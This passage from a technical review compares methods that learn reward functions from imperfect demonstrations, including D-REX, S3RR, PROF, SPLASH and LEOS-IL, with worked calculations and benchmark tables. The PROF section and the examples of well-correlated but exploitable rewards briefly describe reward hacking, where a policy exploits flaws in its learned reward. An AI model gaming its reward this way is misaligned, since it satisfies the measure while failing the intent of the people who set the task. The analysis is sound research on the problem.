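These figures assume that the viewer can score each run. If comparing runs is easier, the viewer can watch pairs from two noise levels and count how often the less noisy run is better. If the levels were equally good, the less noisy run would win at least nine of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time, so ten comparisons can confirm a large difference but not a small one.

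Comparing a few well-chosen noise levels covers most of the failures described above. Comparing the lowest level with one slightly above it can reveal a frozen clone. Comparing the clone with the random policy can reveal a curve that rises throughout, and comparing a middle level with the random policy can show where the curve becomes flat. A 1,000-step run on HalfCheetah lasts 50 seconds, so with ten pairs for each of the three comparisons, watching all 30 pairs side by side would take about 25 minutes.

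Sometimes a single judgment is enough to settle the direction. The method of Pan and colleagues sorts recorded actions into two groups using only the demonstrators' identities, which doesn't show which group is the good one. An expert settles this by labeling a few samples, and one can be enough. A noise ranking has a similar ambiguity if performance is known to either fall or rise throughout as noise increases, and one reliable comparison between the clone and the random policy would resolve it.

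A user who knows the shape of the curve can often fix the noise schedule instead of replacing the method. In the worked example, dropping ε = 0 leaves six pairs of levels, one of them ranked incorrectly. Dropping ε = 0.02 as well leaves three pairs, all ranked correctly. If the curve is flat above ε = 0.2, the user can place most of the levels below that, as de Heuvel and colleagues did for their navigation robot. Changing the schedule does not help if the curve rises throughout or if the important bad behavior is worse than random.

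The curve also needs checking when something other than random actions is used to make the behavior worse. Chen and colleagues trained five AIRL policies with increasingly strong penalties on the size of the network's weights, expecting each to do worse than the one before. But the policies with penalties of 1 and 100 did well, and the one with a penalty of 10 acted at random. Watching a few runs of each policy would have shown that the assumed order was wrong before any reward network was trained on it.

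## Ways to get worse behavior without action noise

D-REX needs behavior at several levels of quality, which it gets by adding random actions to a cloned policy. Researchers have also produced worse behavior by handicapping the learner, altering the recordings, or randomizing tactical decisions instead of individual movements. If several people of different skill have recorded the same task, the recordings may already contain worse behavior, so the learner only has to identify it.

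### Handicapping the learner

Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression (S3RR), Chen and colleagues' follow-up to SSRR, trains several AIRL policies on the same task, each with a different handicap, instead of adding noise to a policy's actions. It assumes that a heavier handicap makes the policy worse. Each policy gets a *degradation level* between 0 and 1, which replaces the noise level. Chen and colleagues tried three handicaps.

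| Handicap | Settings, from lightest to heaviest | Degradation levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0, 0.44, 0.78, 1 |
| Smaller networks | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 layers | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Sparser weights | Penalty of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The weight penalty changes what the policy maximizes. If φ is the list of the policy's weights and κ is the strength of the penalty, training looks for

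$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\left[R(\tau) - \kappa\,\lVert\phi\rVert_1\right]$$

The last term adds up the absolute values of the weights, so training pushes many of them to zero. Suppose a policy has a learned return of 500 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 200. The penalty subtracts 2 at κ = 0.01, 200 at κ = 1 and 20,000 at κ = 100. At κ = 100, the policy should gain far more by shrinking its weights than by imitating the demonstrator.

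The remaining steps are those of SSRR.

S3RR's assumption that heavier handicaps make worse policies is shaky, because each level comes from a separate training run and AIRL can do well or badly by luck. D-REX can run the same clone many times at each noise level, so chance differences between runs average out. In S3RR, running a lucky policy more times does not help, because every run comes from a policy that is too good for its level. Only repeated training at each level would correct this, and S3RR already trains AIRL four or five times where SSRR trains it once.

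The order of the networks is also doubtful. On HalfCheetah, each layer has only four nodes, so a one-layer policy compresses the 17 numbers of the robot's state into four before it computes the six torques. Adding four more layers of the same width doesn't widen this bottleneck, so five layers may be no better than one.

S3RR fits the sigmoid's four free parameters to only four or five levels, compared with 21 in SSRR. With so few levels, the curve can follow chance differences between policies instead of smoothing them out.

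### High correlations and poor policies

Chen and colleagues tested S3RR on HalfCheetah and Ant. The demonstrations averaged 803 on HalfCheetah, where the best scored 1,246, and 1,298 on Ant, where the best scored 1,559.

| Robot | Method | Reward correlation | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 |
| | Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 |
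| | Sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 |
| | SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 |
| Ant | Fewer demonstrations | 0.941 | 956 |
| | Smaller networks | 0.816 | 944 |
| | Sparser weights | 0.741 | 952 |
| | SSRR | 0.970 | 3,944 |

On HalfCheetah, sparser weights gave an almost perfect correlation and a policy that scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration. On Ant, all three handicaps led to policies that scored about a quarter lower than the average demonstration.

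The SSRR rows repeat the results of the 2020 paper, where SSRR learned from other demonstrations, so they are not a side-by-side comparison. Chen and colleagues also report that S3RR did 415% better than SSRR on HalfCheetah. They got this figure by expressing both scores as percentages of the best new demonstration's score, 644% and 229%, and subtracting. The S3RR score is 2.8 times the SSRR score, or 181% better.

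The table shows again that a reward can correlate well with the true reward and still produce a poor policy. On HalfCheetah, the reward learned from fewer demonstrations and the one learned by SSRR have nearly the same correlation, but their policies scored 573 and 2,853. On Ant, the correlation ranges from 0.741 to 0.941 across the three handicaps, while the policies' returns differ by only 12 points. Chen and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best reward model, as with SSRR, but this did not prevent the failures.

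Suppose the learned reward per step is the robot's speed in meters per second plus five times its smoothness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test runs have speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, but their smoothness stays between 0.48 and 0.52. The correlation between learned and true returns is about 0.99. The fastest test run earns about 4 per step, but a robot that stands still, with a smoothness of 1, earns 5. Smoothness hardly varies among the test runs, so they can't reveal this problem.

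Something similar may have happened on Ant. The benchmark's reward for this robot includes a bonus of 1 for every step in a healthy posture, so an Ant that stands still for 1,000 steps earns close to 1,000. Three policies with returns of 944, 952 and 956 could all be making the robot barely move. A reward with a correlation of 0.941 did no better than one with a correlation of 0.741, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the lower correlations may be the cause.

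Performance also did not fall steadily as the weight penalty increased. The policy with the second strongest of the five penalties, 10, acted randomly, while the policy with the strongest, 100, did well. Chen and colleagues mention this when they discuss the low correlation on Ant, so it probably happened there. S3RR then gives its lowest target to the good runs at level 1 and a higher target to the random behavior at level 0.75.

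Chen and colleagues conclude that no single way of degrading the learner is likely to suit every task. Choosing one is hard without the true reward, since sparser weights gave the highest correlation of the three handicaps on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Ant. S3RR was developed partly to produce behavior worse than random, but it doesn't guarantee this. For example, a policy trained on a single demonstration may be clumsy without running backward.

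### Noise added to a finished recording

D-REX and S3RR both have to run policies, on a robot or in a simulator. *PROF* is for cases where this is impossible and the learner has only a fixed collection of recordings. A language model proposes reward functions, and *PROF* chooses among them using a dominance score, which compares an expert trajectory with unlabeled trajectories and with noisy copies of that expert trajectory.

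The method makes each copy of a recording by adding a small random number to every observation and action except those of the last step, which may decide whether the run succeeded. For each quantity, the standard deviation of the noise is 5% of the quantity's own over the run. For example, if the knee torque has a standard deviation of 0.4, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. A single expert trajectory yields 10,000 copies, which take only minutes to make and score.

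The copies don't have to be physically possible, since the reward code only computes a number for each step. But the noise in a copy doesn't affect later steps. In D-REX, a random torque can tip the robot over, and the rest of the run then shows it on the ground. In a copied recording, the robot keeps running with slightly jittery readings. The copies can expose a reward that rises when the readings jitter, but they contain no falls, so examples of serious failure can only come from the unlabeled trajectories.

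The threshold that the other trajectories must stay below is slightly higher than the expert's return. If R is that return and δ is a tolerance of 0.01, then

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} (1+\delta)\,R & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ (1-\delta)\,R & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

For returns of 1,000 and −1,000, the thresholds are 1,010 and −990. The tolerance is there because some of the unlabeled trajectories may be as good as the expert's.

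However, it also lets uninformative rewards pass. For example, a constant reward of 1 per step on HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, gives the expert, the noisy copies and the unlabeled trajectories the same return of 1,000. This is below the threshold of 1,010, so the constant reward gets the highest possible dominance score of 1. A language model asked to reward forward running is unlikely to write such a function, but the example shows that the score can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones once they all pass.

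The method tries to improve the candidates in rounds. It starts with five, shows the language model the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and asks it to explain the difference and write five improved versions. All candidates stay in the pool, and the one with the highest score labels the recordings with rewards. An algorithm that learns from fixed data then trains a policy on them. The table shows the policies' results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for simulated robots. Each total is the sum of the scores on several datasets, where a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

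| Reward used for training | Running robots (9 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) | Robot hand (8 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 |
| Closeness to the expert's steps | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 |
| Generated code, no revision | 686.4 | 397.8 | 129.2 |
| Generated code, 1 round | 724.8 | 405.8 | 124.4 |
| Generated code, 2 rounds | 719.1 | 409.4 | 150.1 |
| Generated code, 3 rounds | 700.0 | 404.4 | 130.6 |

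The generated rewards beat the true reward in most rows, which is possible because the true reward is sometimes hard to learn from. In the mazes, for instance, the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, while the generated code also rewards getting closer. The main competitor, which rewards each step for being close to the expert's nearest step, did better on the robot hand and worse elsewhere.

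Performance rises and then falls with the number of rounds. No candidate leaves the pool, so its highest dominance score can never fall. In the later rounds, the selected reward therefore scored at least as high as before but led to worse policies. According to *PROF*, further rounds stop helping for lack of information and risk *reward hacking*, where a policy exploits flaws in its reward. The main results use the settings with the highest totals, one round for the running robots and two for the other tasks, but a user without the true reward would not know when to stop.

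These totals don't isolate the contribution of the noisy copies, since the unlabeled trajectories make up the other half of the score. The method also starts with better data than D-REX, whose demonstrations may be poor. For the running robots and the hand, the expert trajectory was the one with the highest true return in the dataset. The method therefore assumes that a small disturbance makes an expert's recording worse, which is easier to believe than the same claim about a mediocre clone.

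### Random tactics in place of random steering

SPLASH, which Crowley and colleagues built on D-REX for boats playing capture the flag, keeps the random noise but applies it to the clone's choice among seven tactical options, such as "attack" and "guard". At ε = 0.5, the clone's option has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/7, or about 0.57, and each of the other six has about 0.07.

Hand-written controllers carry out the options, so even at ε = 1 each boat steers competently toward wherever its current option sends it. The noise therefore affects the team's tactics more than its steering. In a long game, this should produce more informative failures than random steering, which mostly makes boats drift. For example, a boat that attacks when it should defend may lose a flag, and the reward network can learn from that loss.

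This approach assumes that someone can write a good set of options and that the clone chooses among them better than chance. Noise can also produce only the failures that some option leads to.

SPLASH then drops every pair of runs whose noise ranking contradicts the score or the outcome of the games. In the remaining pairs, the label therefore agrees with the score whenever the scores differ. Ranking by score would have given the same labels and also kept the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed. The noise ranking thus adds information only for games with equal scores, although the noise still helps produce games of varying quality.

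The method can filter runs this way because it compares whole games. A final score is a poor measure of a 50-step snippet, which may come from a good phase of a lost game. But a 750-second game has 7,500 steps at ten steps per second, and sampling every 40th step leaves about 188 states. The network gets no training signal for the states in between, so SPLASH adds a penalty on abrupt changes in reward between successive samples.

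A further term in the loss compares the end of one game with the start of another. If R₀ is the learned reward of the starting state and R_f that of the final state, the term is

$$\phi = -\psi\,\log\frac{e^{R_f}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_f}}$$

where ψ is 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw. For a win, the loss is 0.13 if the final reward is 2 higher than the starting one, and 0.02 if it is 4 higher, so there is little to gain from widening the gap further. For a defeat, the sign flips. The loss is −2.13 if the final reward is 2 lower than the starting one, −4.02 if it is 4 lower, and keeps falling without limit. In principle, training could go on reducing the total loss just by lowering the reward at the end of defeats, so the size of this reward depends on how long training runs.

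Like D-REX, SPLASH also ranks runs in which the boats do nothing below all the others.

Crowley and colleagues compared SPLASH with D-REX by how well each method's reward agrees with the score. SPLASH had used the score and outcome of every training game and D-REX had not, so part of SPLASH's lead comes from this extra information. The lead would probably shrink if D-REX could also drop the pairs whose ranking conflicts with the score. Crowley and colleagues also removed the components of SPLASH one at a time, and report that the score filter, the comparison of starting and final states, and the smoothing penalty each helped the reward track the game's progress.

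### Skill differences already in the recordings

The methods above make behavior worse on purpose. Pan and colleagues instead start from recordings by several demonstrators and estimate how skilled each one is. Their method, Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning (LEOS-IL), treats each demonstrator as a mixture of the same good policy and the same bad one. If α_i is the skill of demonstrator i, the state–action pairs in their recordings follow the distribution

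$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho_{good}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{bad}(s,a)$$

Nobody labels the pairs as good or bad, but knowing who made each recording is enough to learn how good a step is. Suppose Ana follows the good policy 80% of the time and Ben 20%, and both recorded the same number of steps. A step that only the good policy would take comes from Ana with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and a step that only the bad policy would take comes from her with probability 0.2. If f is the probability that a step is good, the probability that Ana recorded it is 0.2 + 0.6f, so a network trained to guess who recorded a step also learns how good the step is.

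If Ana and Ben were equally skilled, the network could do no better than output 0.5 for every step, and it would learn nothing. LEOS-IL therefore depends on differences in skill, just as D-REX depends on differences in noise.

The skill levels are unknown too, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating the scores. It begins with random skill levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the scoring network as if they were correct. It then sets each demonstrator's skill to the share of their steps that score above 0.5, and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same skill, the method starts again from new random values. An expert then checks a few steps in case "good" and "bad" are swapped.

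In the next stage, reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward of −log(1 − f), which is 0.69 for a step with a score of 0.5 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9. The scoring network keeps training during this stage, with the highest-scoring recorded steps as good examples and the new policy's own steps as bad ones, much as in GAIL. Pan and colleagues note that maximizing this reward doesn't always recover the good policy, since a policy might repeat a few steps with very high scores. Their proof of recovery assumes that no policy can gain reward this way.

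They tested the method on four simulated robots. The good policy was fully trained, and the bad policy was an early copy from the same training run. In the harder test, each of six demonstrators followed the good policy in only 5% to 15% of steps.

| Robot | Good policy | Average demonstration | LEOS-IL | Best other method | GAIL on good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,816 | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
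| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 5,222 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 71 | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 1,063 | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

The "best other method" is the highest score among five imitation methods that learned from the same mixed recordings. LEOS-IL beat all five on every robot and came close to GAIL trained only on the good steps, which a real user couldn't identify. But it never matched the good policy. In an easier test, with skill levels from 0.1 to 0.9, it scored 8,751 on HalfCheetah, below the demonstrations' average of 9,989.

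LEOS-IL tries to find the best behavior already in the recordings, so it has no good policy to recover if no demonstrator ever runs well. D-REX instead aims to learn a reward that also favors behavior better than any demonstration.

The estimated skill levels are less accurate when the demonstrators are similar. In the harder test on Ant, the method estimated skills of 0.15 to 0.25 for demonstrators whose true skills were 0.05 to 0.15. The estimates were all about 0.1 too high but in the right order. After the offline stage, only 52% of the steps that the network labeled good on Ant were good. Continued learning in the next stage raised this to 98%. Without that stage's relabeling, the policy's return fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

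Two features of the experiments make the task easier than it would be with real people. Pan and colleagues built each demonstrator by mixing samples from the same two policies, so the recordings fit the method's model exactly. They also set the share of recorded steps that the method treats as good to the true average, which was 10% in the harder test. On Ant, raising this setting to 15% lowered the return from 5,932 to 3,663, and 20% lowered it to 1,757. Setting it to 5% barely lowered the return, so a user who doesn't know the true share is better off guessing low.

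Real demonstrators also differ in ways unrelated to skill. Suppose Ana, the better of the two runners, is the only one who drags her left leg. Every step with a dragging leg then comes from Ana, so the network learns to score such steps highly. The same error occurs in D-REX because random actions disrupt the habit as well as the running.

Pan and colleagues say that LEOS-IL does not rely on performance falling steadily as noise increases. They say this assumption may fail in more complex tasks, but they did not test it or compare LEOS-IL with D-REX. D-REX can start from a single demonstration, whereas LEOS-IL needs at least two demonstrators of different skill and a record of who gave each demonstration. Kim and colleagues' method, which narrows down the reward using several imperfect demonstrators, needs an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best.
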